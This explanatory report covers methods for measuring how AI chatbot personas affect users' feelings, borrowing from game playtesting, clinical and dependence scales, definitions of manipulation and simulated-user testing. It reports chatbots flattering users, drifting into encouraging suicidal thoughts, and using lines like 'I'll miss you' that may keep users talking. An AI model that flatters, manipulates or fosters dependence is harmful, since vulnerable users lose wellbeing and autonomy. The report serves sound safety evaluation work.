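# Measuring the emotional impact of AI personas on users before deployment

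## How game studios test players' feelings, and what a persona test must find

An AI persona is the designed personality of a chatbot, meaning its tone, its warmth, what it claims about itself and how it relates to the user. Two chatbots can give the same correct answer and leave people feeling quite different, and companies now design for that difference. Their choices can go wrong. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT after users complained that it was overly flattering, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI introduces user controls for ChatGPT tone and enthusiasm*.

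Measuring a persona's emotional impact before deployment means finding out how talking with it affects people's feelings while the company can still change the product. Game studios have done something similar for decades. In the 1970s, Atari sent staff into arcades to study players. The methods that grew out of such work are a sensible place to start, although studios developed them to answer a different question.

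### Games user research and the playtest

Games user research studies players during a game's development to improve the game before release. Its main method is the playtest, a session in which people from the intended audience play an unfinished game while researchers collect data. *Towards Democratisation of Games User Research* (Denisova, Bromley and colleagues, 2024) defines playtesting by its purpose of finding changes that would bring the game closer to the experience the designer had in mind and to what players expect. The researchers start with a precise question and choose methods to answer it, usually collecting both behavioural data (can the player do this?) and attitudinal data (does the player like this?). They watch people play, question them afterwards and write a report, and the developers decide what to change.

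Most studios work less formally than that. In *The Audience*, McAllister estimates that about 99% of studios have no professional user researcher. This is a rough personal estimate, but it is consistent with interviews with small teams, whose designers and producers run the tests themselves.

Teams test different things at different stages of a game's development. In Games User Research's *Five essential playtests throughout development*, the consultant Steve Bromley matches tests to stages roughly as follows.

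| Stage | What the team needs to know | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Who the players are, and when and how they play | Interviews with players of competing games |
| Early prototype | Whether the core of the game is fun | Informal one-to-one sessions with a small playable sample |
| Production | Whether players understand what to do | One-to-one observation, with questions |
| Beta | Where the game is too hard or badly paced | Surveys of many players |
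| After launch | Where players give up | Telemetry (automatic records of what users do), plus interviews or surveys |

Early findings are more useful because the team can still act on them. Randelshofer, Tu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 senior designers for *Theory, Experience, and Instinct*. The designers have worked at the largest studios, where a game can cost more than 50 million dollars. Once artwork and code are in the game engine, even a modest change needs technical work from several teams, and one interviewee said that by then "getting a mandate for change is really hard".

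The tests are usually small and short. Ten independent developers told Bjarnason, Linåker and Fagerholm (2026), in *Experimentation Practices in Indie Game Startups*, that 8 to 10 people are generally enough for an in-person playtest and that a test commonly lasts between a weekend and a week. Some run for several weeks, but developers keep updating the game during that time, so comments from the start and the end concern different versions.

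*Understanding the Contribution of Biometrics to Games User Research* (Mirza-babaei, Long and colleagues, 2011) describes a well-equipped laboratory furnished like a living room. The player sat about two metres from a television, with a camera pointed at his face, a microphone nearby and two sensors on the fingers of his left hand. In a separate room, the researchers watched the game, the player and the sensor readings on a single screen. Six students each played the first two levels of a shooting game. Whenever the reading from a player's skin jumped, a researcher noted the time, then played that moment back after the session and asked the player what had been going on. One player had been driving a damaged buggy and could not tell whether it was about to explode. From his answer, the researchers learned that the game gave players too little information about the state of the vehicle.

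### Describing and recording a feeling

Researchers call what a person feels at a given moment affect, and they often describe it on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant the feeling is, and arousal is how activated or calm the person is. Terror and delight are both high in arousal but opposite in valence. Gloom and contentment are also opposite in valence, but both are low in arousal. The scheme is crude, since it cannot separate anger from fear, but it corresponds fairly well to what instruments can measure.

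The two scales can easily diverge in a test. The research company Vertical Slice recorded one newcomer's arousal over three levels of *Pure*, an off-road racing game whose designers wanted the big jumps to thrill people. According to UXPA Magazine's *Using Biometrics to Reveal Insights into the Player Experience*, the player's arousal peaked at the first large jump. It also rose before the first race, when he was looking forward to it, and at other moments it reflected frustration with confusing parts of the game. The researchers could not distinguish these feelings from the sensor trace alone, so they had to ask him.

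Studios therefore collect several kinds of data. Sensors measure skin conductance, which changes with sweat gland activity and tracks arousal, and facial muscle activity, which gives some indication of valence. These measurements run continuously and are hard for players to fake, but a peak has many possible causes. Think-aloud sessions, in which players say what is passing through their minds as they play, can reveal the cause, although many people find this unnatural and talking can disrupt their play.

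Questionnaires are cheap and let researchers compare large groups, but they rely on memory. When Vertical Slice asked players to graph their experience straight after a session, almost all of them drew a line with one peak or one trough, even when they had played for only twenty minutes. The remaining kind of evidence is behaviour, which includes what an observer sees and what telemetry records, such as how long people play and where they stop. It shows what people did, but not necessarily how they felt about it. The developers whom Bjarnason and colleagues interviewed still needed observation and interviews alongside their telemetry because, as one put it, "fun is so subjective".

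### Setting a persona

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program that learns to continue text and can therefore write in the voice of almost any character. Developers give it a default character, usually a helpful assistant, and have three ways to refine it. A tester should know which one they used, because the methods differ in how reliably the chatbot stays in character.

Training changes the model itself. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three models to adopt each of eleven personas, including a sarcastic, a loving and a sycophantic one (sycophancy means agreeing with and flattering users more than is warranted). For each persona, they wrote about ten first-person statements, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". A larger model used these statements to answer a set of questions in character, and training pushed the smaller model towards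 those answers and away from its own. The smaller model then generated thousands of self-descriptions and conversations with itself for further training. A persona is roughly a manner that runs through everything a chatbot produces, including its refusals. When a user asked the trained models where to buy steroids, the caring, sarcastic and poetic versions all declined to help, each in its own manner.

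Written instructions are the quicker way to give a model a persona. The developer puts instructions before the conversation and leaves the model itself unchanged. Users can often add their own. OpenAI's *Personalizing ChatGPT* (2026) invites them to describe how they would like ChatGPT to respond, and a menu in ChatGPT lets them set warmth and enthusiasm to More, Default or Less. Those two settings alone make nine combinations, so a company that tests only the default has tested one of nine personas its users may meet.

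The third way is to alter the model's activations, the long list of numbers it computes at each step of composing a reply. In the simplest version, researchers record the activations while the model displays a trait and while it displays the opposite, then subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction, v, that represents the trait. Adding it to the activations h, as h + λv, strengthens the trait, and the multiplier λ sets how much. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, trained such a direction for "relationship-seeking" behaviour, meaning warmth, humour, simulated emotion and signs of personal interest in the user. They made five versions of one model, from λ = −1 (cold and formal) to λ = +1 (most eager for a relationship). This method is attractive for research because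 researchers can vary warmth by set amounts and participants cannot easily change it by talking to the model.

Steering a model too strongly can make its replies less coherent. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compared steering with plain instructions on 50 behaviours. For personality traits, steering scored slightly higher, at 90.8 out of 100 against 87.9 for the same model under instructions. But across all behaviours, coherence dropped to 49.3 from about 88, and it fell steadily as the steering got stronger. Kirk and colleagues, who first checked their versions on 297 people, found hardly any loss of coherence over the range they used. A tester who skips that check could end up measuring how people react to incoherent replies rather than to the persona.

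None of these methods guarantees that the persona will stay consistent. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tracked three models' activations during long conversations. Requests for code or practical instructions kept the models close to their default character, while emotional disclosures from vulnerable users moved them away from it. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, a model drifted so far that it encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a normal range mitigated this. The users most at risk may therefore be talking to a character that nobody designed, and a short, cheerful test session will not reveal it.

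### Testing the model and testing the person

Testing a persona can mean testing the model's output or studying the people who use it. In the first kind of test, researchers send the model a fixed set of messages, or have another language model play the user, and score the replies. In the second, they measure what people feel and do when they use the persona, and whether that changes over time.

Kirk and colleagues measured both how chatbots behave and how they affect users. They put 100 test messages to 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and had another model, GPT-4.1, rate the replies for relationship-seeking on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings rose by almost one point a year. Because these ratings don't show whether users are better or worse off, the researchers also ran randomised controlled trials, which assign people to conditions by chance so that differences in outcome can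 be attributed to the condition. In one trial, 2,028 British adults talked with an assigned version of a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered questions a month later.

Testing the model is cheap, and a company can repeat the test after every change and include extreme situations without putting anyone at risk. The test can catch a persona that begs users not to leave, but it can't show whether the begging upsets them, amuses them or keeps them up at night. A persona whose replies have no faults may still suit some people badly. It therefore makes sense to test the model first and then people, and to base any claim about feelings mainly on the second test.

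### Intended feelings and unnoticed harm

Game designers usually know what they want players to feel, and the feeling may be unpleasant. Horror games are meant to frighten, and a hard level should frustrate players for a while so that beating it is a pleasure. Mirza-babaei and colleagues cite this "intentional challenge and emotion" as a reason that methods for testing websites do not transfer directly to games. A playtest can therefore use the designer's intention as its standard. The makers of *Pure*, for example, wanted players to feel excited at the jumps, so the researchers looked for excitement there.

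That standard is inadequate for a persona. A persona can make users feel cared for, as its designer intended, and still cause distress when a conversation ends, foster a dependence that displaces other relationships, or manipulate users into choices they would not otherwise make. A playtest would count this persona as a success. Asking users whether they enjoyed themselves will not reveal the dependence or manipulation, because growing dependence can feel like fondness and manipulation often works because the person has not noticed it.

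The trials by Kirk and colleagues give some support to this worry. They use psychology's distinction between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it again. The two usually occur together, but one can occur without the other, as in gambling. On a scale of 0 to 100, participants at first rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. Over the same month, users' sadness at the end of conversations grew, and it grew faster with the relationship-seeking versions. A studio running a weekend playtest would have recorded the high early ratings but missed both later changes.

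Game studios use telemetry to track how many players return after a day or a week, and they treat high retention as a good sign. For a companion chatbot, high retention could mean that users find it useful or that they cannot stop using it.

It is still unclear how common the serious cases are. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users of AI companions grieved when an update changed the companion's personality. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies, which found that people form meaningful bonds with robots and chatbots, but that the evidence falls short of showing true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. A tester would therefore be wrong to assume that every affectionate user is in trouble. A persona test must allow for a finding of no harm, and it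 must have a fair chance of detecting harm where it exists.

### An invented example

Suppose a company must test two versions of a voice companion, an app that adults talk to aloud in the evenings, before release. Both versions use the same model, voice and memory of past conversations, and both give equally full and useful answers. They differ only in their written instructions about warmth. If the warm version were also more helpful, nobody could tell whether warmth or helpfulness had caused the effect on users.

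ChatGPT's warmth setting comes close to this. According to OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT*, turning the warmth down is not supposed to change the length or completeness of an answer. When a user asks for advice on a job interview, the warmer setting opens with "You've got this", while the cooler one goes straight to researching the company and practising answers.

A user might come home after a bad day at work. The warm companion tells her it has been thinking about her, and when she says goodnight, it replies that it will miss her. The neutral one acknowledges the bad day, asks whether she would like to talk about it, and wishes her goodnight. After one evening, she may well prefer the warm version. The company also needs to know whether, a month later, she has stopped calling her sister, whether an outage would upset her, and whether "I'll miss you" keeps her talking when she had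 meant to go to bed. It needs to test the neutral version just as carefully, because someone in distress could read an even tone as indifference. Tech Digest reported that OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users found it too cold.

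## Turning distress, dependence and manipulation into measures

The company's three questions about the woman with the voice companion correspond to three harms, and a tester has to define each one before deciding how to score it. Distress is strong unpleasant feeling that the persona causes or worsens, during use or when access ends, as in an outage. Dependence is a felt need for the persona that persists even as the benefit falls or the person loses something elsewhere in life, such as the woman's calls to her sister. Manipulation is influencing someone by exploiting their feelings or weaknesses, or by misleading them, instead of by giving reasons. "I'll miss you" at bedtime may be an example.

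People can report distress fairly directly. They can also report feeling that they need a persona, but they are worse at judging how this dependence harms them, and they may not notice manipulation at all. Testers therefore have to keep checking validity, the degree to which a score reflects what it is supposed to measure. A questionnaire can give very consistent scores and still measure the wrong thing.

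### Distress

The quickest measure is the affect grid, which the psychologist James Russell and two colleagues published in 1989. It is a nine-by-nine grid with valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical axis, and a person marks one cell to show how they feel right now. Kirk and colleagues had participants mark a grid immediately before and after each conversation about an emotional topic. The first mark matters because people often open a companion app when they already feel bad, and without it the persona would appear to have caused that feeling.

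The grid records only how a user feels at the time. Someone can finish a conversation cheerful and still lie awake that night. A drop in arousal could also mean either that the persona soothed the user or that it bored them.

For longer periods, researchers borrow questionnaires that doctors use to decide who needs further assessment. The PHQ-9 (Patient Health Questionnaire) covers nine symptoms of depression, and the GAD-7 (Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale) covers seven of anxiety. People rate how often each symptom has bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". A total of 10 or more on either is the usual threshold for follow-up. Kirk and colleagues used a four-item version, with two items on depression (little interest or pleasure in things, and feeling down or hopeless) and two on anxiety (feeling on edge, and being unable to stop worrying).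 People who score 3 or more on either pair may need a fuller assessment.

The World Health Organization's WHO-5 measures well-being rather than distress, using five positive statements such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". People rate how often each statement was true over the past two weeks, from 0 (at no time) to 5 (all of the time). The tester adds the ratings and multiplies by four to get a score out of 100. Someone who answers 3, 3, 2, 4 and 2 scores 56, just above 50, the level at which clinicians commonly start to look for depression.

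Because these scales cover a two-week window, they can't measure the effect of a single session. Scores also reflect everything else in a person's life, such as work and illness, so the average would move detectably only if the persona had a sizeable effect or the test included a great many people. The average is also arguably the wrong measure, because it can improve when three people in a hundred become depressed and the other 97 feel slightly better. A tester should also count how many people cross the threshold with each version of the persona.

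Kirk and colleagues pooled the answers to 23 questions, taken from these scales and two others on loneliness and social contact, into one score for emotional health and another for social health. Pooling reduces noise, but the pooled scores have no clinical threshold. The four-item version also leaves out the PHQ-9's question about thoughts of death or self-harm, the one a company would most need answered.

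### What went wrong with a popular game questionnaire

A tester from a game studio will already have questionnaires available. The best known is the Game Experience Questionnaire, which researchers at Eindhoven University of Technology developed in the 2000s. In its core part, players rate 33 statements from 0 to 4 after a session. The ratings produce seven scores: competence, immersion, flow (complete absorption in the activity), tension, challenge, positive affect and negative affect.

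Hundreds of studies used the Game Experience Questionnaire before anyone checked it properly. Its developers never published a full validation in a peer-reviewed journal. When Law, Brühlmann and Mekler tested it in 2018 with answers from 633 players, they could not fully reproduce its seven scores. Johnson, Gardner and Perry reached a similar result that year with 571 players. If a questionnaire measures seven different things, answers to the items on any one of them should rise and fall together and stay fairly separate from the rest. Here, the items for tension, negative affect and challenge were mostly to blame, because they overlapped. This overlap makes it harder for a game designer to tell whether players found a level hard or merely annoying. It is a more serious problem when testing a persona, because the purpose of the test is to detect unpleasant feelings.

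Johnson and colleagues also tested PENS, the Player Experience of Need Satisfaction, which performed better, although the items on competence and on ease of control did not separate well. PENS is based on a theory of motivation in which people need to feel capable, free to choose and connected to others. It scores those three needs, plus presence (the sense of being inside the game world) and intuitive controls. The Player Experience Inventory, which Vanden Abeele and colleagues published in 2020, is the most carefully developed of the three. They consulted 64 experts and tested it on 529 players. Five of its ten scores concern the player's immediate response to the design, such as whether the goals are clear, and the other five concern the experience that results, such as mastery, curiosity and meaning.

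None of these measures would suit a persona without changes. A high PENS score for connection is a good sign in a multiplayer game, but from a lonely user of a companion app it could mean comfort or the beginning of a problem. A company that rewords a questionnaire for its chatbot has in effect made a new one, so it should test whether the items still group as intended before relying on the scores.

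### Scales for dependence

Chatbot researchers have often done such rewording. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for four weeks and measured their loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. In OpenAI's companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) cite an earlier publication for each measure. Only the scale for problematic use was written for chatbots. The table lists these four measures with the item that Kirk and colleagues used for separation distress, meaning sadness or unease when conversations end or access stops.

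| Measure | Original purpose | What people rate | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ULS-8 | Loneliness in general; a short form of the 20-item UCLA scale | Eight statements, such as "I lack companionship" | Average from 1 (never) to 4 (always) |
| Lubben scale, six items | Risk of isolation among older adults | How many relatives and friends they see, confide in or could call on | Average from 0 to 5; higher means more contact |
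| ADS-9 (affective dependence) | Emotional dependence on another person | Distress at separation, and the feeling of needing the other (here, the chatbot) | Average from 1 to 5 |
| PCUS (problematic ChatGPT use) | Problematic use of ChatGPT, modelled on gaming disorder | Eleven statements on preoccupation, loss of control and impairment | Each item from 1 to 4 |
| Separation distress | Closeness between people | "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" | One item, 0 to 100 |

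The ULS-8 measures loneliness rather than dependence, but it belongs in the set because loneliness may lead people to use a chatbot and may also result from using one. A tester cannot tell which happened without a score from before the test. Pairing the ULS-8 with the Lubben scale helps distinguish loneliness from social isolation, since the woman in the example might feel less lonely while she sees less of her sister.

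The ADS-9 is harder to validate because it comes from research on people who cannot bear to be apart from someone. *Anxiety, emotional abuse, and physical activity as correlates of AI-related affective dependence*, a study of adolescents, describes the conversion. The researchers took the craving items from a scale for close relationships, replaced the partner with AI, and toned down any remaining romantic language. Five experts then judged the items relevant and clear. Their agreement suggests the wording is sound, but it can't show that a high score predicts the same problems with AI as it does in relationships between people.

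Dependence also has no true baseline, because nobody can depend on a chatbot they have never used. Fang and colleagues therefore first measured dependence and problematic use after a week of conversations, when some of the effect may already have happened. The averages were 1.45 on the dependence scale and 1.20 on the problematic use scale, where 1 is the lowest possible score. Across the nine dependence items, 1.45 comes to about 13 points when the minimum is 9, so most people were choosing the lowest answer to most questions. A small rise in such an average could come from everyone shifting slightly or from a few people shifting a lot, and only the second would be alarming.

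A tester who wants to compare results with published ones should also check the answer format. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, a review of the available instruments, reports that Yu and colleagues developed the PCUS with 1,040 Taiwanese adults and that steady scores on retesting support it. But the review gives a score range of 11 to 55, while eleven items with four possible answers each can add up to no more than 44. Fang and colleagues give the range as 1 to 5 in one place and 1 to 4 elsewhere, and an average of 2 means something different on each scale.

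The separation distress item is crude but has some advantages. It covers a particular chatbot in a particular week, and scores can change over time. Kirk and colleagues also checked it against behaviour. At the end of the study, participants could choose to say goodbye to the chatbot, which took up their own time. Those who did had an average separation distress score of 65.6, against 35.9 among those who did not.

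Still, a person can be sad at the end of a good holiday without depending on it. The item's meaning also changes during a trial, because "finished this week" means a break until Monday for the first three weeks but a permanent end in the last. Kirk and colleagues report that the final week drove the rise in scores, so part of the rise may be a reaction to losing access rather than a need that had been building all month, though a company would have reason to care about either.

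Their measure of reliance is harder to interpret. It combines whether users agreed with "I wish I could talk to the AI about problems or decisions" between sessions and whether they agreed that they had used the chatbot's information or advice that week. Anyone who got good advice would agree with the second part.

This kind of mixing is common. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies of problematic AI use and compared what each set out to study with what its questions covered. Researchers had adapted scales from ones about social media, smartphones, computers and, in one case, fast food. Some questionnaires combined "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT", "ChatGPT is like an intimate friend" and a preference for looking things up with ChatGPT into a single score. Of the six studies meant to examine emotional dependence,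 only one had questions mainly about it, and four actually measured compulsive use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* also criticizes such scales because they can confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence, where someone needs the tool to get their work done.

Newer scales made for chatbots help a little. The AI Chatbot Dependence Scale has eight items, covering matters such as trusting answers too much and finding it hard to manage without the tool. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* notes that the scale has no clinical cut-off, so no particular score marks a person as unwell. *AI Chatbot Dependence as an Indirect Link*, which uses the same scale, warns against reading its scores as addiction or harm, and records hours of use separately because heavy use may be productive. The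 scale in *Development and validation of the conversational AI dependence scale* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the definition of dependence given above. Its 20 items cover loss of control, withdrawal, use of the chatbot to change one's mood, and negative effects on life. However, it was developed for Chinese college students, so a company with an evening companion for adults would have to check that it works for those users.

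### Keen users and ill ones

Games researchers have argued for years about whether scales like these detect illness or enthusiasm. In 2013 the American Psychiatric Association listed internet gaming disorder as a condition needing further study. A person must meet five of its nine criteria within a year. The criteria include thinking about games when not playing, needing to play for longer, playing to relieve a bad mood and losing interest in other hobbies. A devoted, healthy player could meet those four. The World Health Organization adopted a stricter definition when it made gaming disorder a diagnosis in 2019. It requires impaired control, growing priority over other activities and continued play despite harm, with significant impairment that normally lasts at least a year.

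In a 2007 study of 442 players of an online role-playing game, Charlton and Danforth found that some supposed symptoms of addiction (thinking about the game a lot, playing more over time, feeling a buzz) went together with mere enthusiasm. Conflict with the rest of life, withdrawal and relapse formed a separate group. A scale that gives both groups equal weight will therefore count some keen players as addicts. Satchell and colleagues later took a social media addiction questionnaire, replaced social media with spending time with friends in person, and gave it to 807 people. Under the usual scoring, 69% of them qualified as addicted to spending time with friends.

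When gaming disorder was still a proposed diagnosis, Aarseth and colleagues objected in a 2017 open letter that the research was poor, that the criteria leaned too heavily on those for drugs and gambling, and that the diagnosis would stigmatise healthy children. Rumpf and colleagues replied the next year that clinics were already seeing people whose gaming had wrecked their schooling or work, and that a recognised diagnosis would help them get treatment. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the critics mostly accept that some players are in serious trouble, and the official definition requires impairment, which excludes people who merely play a lot. Much of the dispute is about questionnaires that ignore this requirement. Przybylski, Weinstein and Murayama (2017) surveyed nearly 19,000 adults in four countries and estimated that between 0.3% and 1% of people might qualify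 for a diagnosis.

This dispute also applies to the PCUS, which was modelled on internet gaming disorder, and it has begun again over chatbots. Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, count at least four scales of ChatGPT addiction, all based on criteria for substance use. They see another moral panic about a new technology, and insist on convincing evidence of impaired control and negative consequences before anyone calls heavy use an addiction.

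Others think evidence of addiction is emerging. In *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) used 334 posts and comments from online boards to distinguish people who escape into role-play, people attached to a companion and people who cannot stop pursuing questions. PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* reports that many posters described a chatbot taking over their thoughts, and that some had tried to quit and failed. Failed attempts to quit are the kind of evidence Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues want, and they are much harder to dismiss as enthusiasm. But people who post about their addiction are a self-selected group, so the study can show that such cases exist but not how common they are. In *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, Treuer and Incze (2026) also favour a behavioural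 addiction framework, and discuss rare cases in which heavy use may contribute to psychotic symptoms in vulnerable people. Their paper is a viewpoint based on early clinical observations.

Attachment is a separate claim, which the 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* examines alongside addiction. As Dolan describes it, the team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo started from classic attachment theory, which counts a bond as attachment if the person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them when upset, uses them as a secure base for exploring the world, and feels distress at separation. Impram said the team wanted to see "what researchers had actually measured" before accepting their labels. By that standard, the 12 studies did not provide enough evidence of either attachment or a distinct addiction.

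That judgement rests on only 12 studies, two of them preprints. The review is narrative and does not claim to be exhaustive, and its selection of studies had to be reconstructed after the original search logs were lost. Better studies might still find attachment in the strict sense. Either way, testers can use the four functions to see how little the current measures cover. The measures above include separation distress, and their coverage of a wish to discuss problems with the chatbot comes close to a second function. They have no item for the secure base, in which a good bond makes people bolder elsewhere, although it is the one function that might distinguish a companion that helps people from one that isolates them.

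A company doesn't have to decide before release whether users are addicted, and it couldn't diagnose a disorder that normally takes a year to establish. It can report that more users of the warm version lost sleep, or tried to cut down and failed, without calling this addiction.

### Liking, wanting and satisfaction

Dependence is harder to spot because people don't always enjoy what they seek. The distinction between liking and wanting comes largely from the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, stopped seeking food and would starve even with it beside them. But when researchers put sugar water in their mouths, they licked their lips as other rats do. They still felt pleasure but had lost the drive to seek food. The reverse seems to happen in addiction, where people crave a drug they no longer much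 enjoy.

Kirk and colleagues measured liking by how likeable and engaging participants rated the chatbot after each conversation, and wanting by their weekly separation distress. They then calculated each participant's trend on both measures. If the two rise or fall together, they see no problem. If liking rises while wanting does not, they call it healthy satiation. If wanting rises while liking falls, they treat it as a sign that dependency may be forming.

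The measure of liking is sound, but the measure of wanting is more doubtful, because sadness that something is over isn't quite the same as a drive to go back to it. The natural measure of wanting would be whether people open the app unprompted. This study couldn't test that, because participants had a conversation scheduled every weekday and were paid £12 an hour, with a bonus for each completed week. The researchers did ask at the end how likely people were to seek AI companionship in future, which comes closer to measuring wanting but still only captures an intention. A company testing its own app could leave some days free and see who comes back and whether they enjoy it.

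The split also explains why satisfaction ratings can't substitute for measures of wellbeing. A rating captures how much someone liked a conversation while that liking is fresh, whereas wellbeing concerns the person's life, including the hours that the conversation replaced. In the month-long trial, 93.2% of participants agreed that they had enjoyed the study, yet the relationship-seeking versions brought no detectable gain in emotional or social health over the cold ones. Users may also like a warm persona partly because it agrees with them. On a standard test of sycophancy, Kirk and colleagues' model scored 36.9% at the coldest setting they tried and 88.6% at the warmest.

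### What would count as manipulation

The measures described so far rely heavily on what users report. Self-reports are not adequate for detecting manipulation. Philosophers and lawyers also disagree about what manipulation is, and their definitions lead to different tests.

| Definition | What a test would have to observe |
|---|---|
| Hidden influence that exploits a weakness (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) | Whether users recognised the influence, and whether they object once someone explains it |
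| Leading a person into faulty beliefs, desires or emotions (Noggle, 1996) | Whether the replies contain falsehoods or stir up feelings that do not fit the facts |
| Influence without care for whether it gives the person good reasons (Klenk, 2022) | How the company chose the persona, for instance by what kept people talking |
| Manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort a decision and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm (European Union AI Act, 2024) | A decision that users would not otherwise have made, and the harm that follows |

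When a user tries to go to bed and her AI companion says it will miss her, whether this is manipulation depends on the definition. On the first definition it may not be, since she knows she is talking to software and recognizes the appeal, unless the purpose of the remark is hidden from her. On Noggle's it probably is, even if she laughs and goes to bed, because the program will not miss her and any guilt she feels is misplaced. On Klenk's account, the answer depends on why the company used the line, which has to be found in its records rather than in the conversation. The line is manipulative if the developers kept it because it lengthened sessions, but it may be merely a mistake if a writer thought it was kind. Under the European law, one late night would hardly be enough harm, though months of lost sleep might be.

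Intent is an awkward criterion for manipulation by AI. We can ask a human manipulator what he was trying to do, but a language model may have learned a line that keeps users awake because people rated it highly in training, without anyone intending that effect. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), Carroll, Chan and colleagues treat intent as one of four things to examine, along with the system's incentives, the covertness of the influence and the harm, and they admit that intent is hard to measure.

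The definition of manipulation at the start of this section doesn't depend on intent. It requires evidence of the means, such as an appeal to guilt or a false claim to have feelings, and evidence that those means changed what users did. Testers can find the means in transcripts. To test whether a companion keeps users talking by saying it will miss them, they need a comparison group whose companion says only goodnight, and a record of when each group stopped talking. If both groups stay equally long, the claim to miss users is still false, but it isn't the reason they stay.

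## Screening a persona with simulated users before people meet it

The company with two voice companions can collect transcripts of both before it recruits anyone. It gives a language model, called a simulated user, the description of a user to play and has the model talk with each companion at length. Another model, called a grader, scores the companion's replies. This is the cheapest step in testing a persona, but the scores measure only how the persona behaves, not how it affects people.

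### Setting up the conversations

The tester first writes a profile for each simulated user. "You are lonely" is a poor profile, because the simulated user will probably mention being lonely in the first message and then keep repeating it. A better profile includes a situation, a purpose and some resistance. For example, a woman has had a bad day at work, wants to be in bed by eleven, hasn't called her sister for a week, and changes the subject if anyone mentions it. Other users might be a widower who has started cancelling on friends and a man who keeps asking whether the companion loves him. The set should also include a contented user who wants help with a recipe, because a persona also fails if it refers him to a crisis line.

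For *Stress Testing Chatbots to Make Them Safe*, Frances (2026) interviewed Monperrus and Stenqvist, who develop tests using simulated patients based on clinical descriptions of psychosis, suicidal thinking, eating disorders and isolation. They worry most about drift, in which a chatbot may respond well when a user first mentions suicide but give way as the user pushes back, so they want to know what happens after 20, 50 or 100 exchanges. Lu and colleagues found the same kind of drift in their simulated conversations.

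A simulated user is better suited to finding drift than a fixed script because it responds to whatever the persona has just said, while a script's next line may make no sense after an unexpected reply. But no two simulated conversations are alike, so the tester has to run each profile many times with each version of the persona before comparing the versions.

The grader needs a written policy that restates the definitions of harm as questions about a single reply. For the voice companion, the questions might include whether the reply claims feelings the program doesn't have, gives the user a reason to feel guilty about leaving, or presents the companion as better than her friends. The policy should also include a question about whether the reply acknowledges that she is upset. Otherwise, the neutral version could get a perfect score by ignoring her.

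The difference between a good reply and a poor one can be subtle, even when neither contains a forbidden word. In an example from Monperrus and Stenqvist, a patient says nobody cares. A good therapist accepts the feeling and asks what lies behind the thought, while a poor chatbot agrees that nobody cares. The grader should also score every reply, because a persona can plead with a user in its tenth message and behave perfectly in its twentieth.

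### Checking the grader

The grader is a language model too, and it may be biased towards the same warm phrases as the persona it grades. The usual check is to have clinicians score a sample of the replies without seeing the grader's scores. Monperrus and Stenqvist would also test the grader on cases where the right answer is already known, and on harmful replies written to score well. When Frances interviewed them, they had not yet validated their own test with clinicians.

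Clinicians also disagree with one another. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company reports that experts scoring replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance reached the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time. How good that is depends on how often they would have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common correction, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

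which is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement. Suppose two clinicians each accept half of the replies. They would agree 50% of the time by chance, so agreement of 71% to 77% gives a kappa of 0.42 to 0.54. If each accepts 80% of the replies, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to between 0.09 and 0.28. A tester should therefore publish the share of replies that clinicians accepted along with their rate of agreement, and should look separately at the replies that divided them. On those replies, the grader has no settled answer to match.

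### OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance

OpenAI has a test category called "emotional reliance", which covers unhealthy emotional dependence on, or attachment to, a chatbot. Its written guide distinguishes healthy use from signs of exclusive attachment that comes at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. More than 170 clinicians helped with this and related work, some by writing ideal replies and others by rating the model's replies. OpenAI estimates that about 0.15% of weekly users showed possible signs of heightened attachment.

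For the first version of the test, in October 2025, OpenAI assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations instead of using simulated users, and had a grader judge the model's responses. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.507 for the August version of GPT-5 and 0.976 for the October version, where 1 means that no response broke the policy.

On that test, failures fell by about 95%. OpenAI estimated that they fell by about 80% in real traffic. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found 42% fewer undesired answers. These percentages should differ somewhat, because the comparisons used different conversations and, in the clinicians' case, a different starting model. But the automated test showed the largest improvement. OpenAI also used its guides to teach the model and to track its performance, so a high score partly shows that the model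 had learned the guides.

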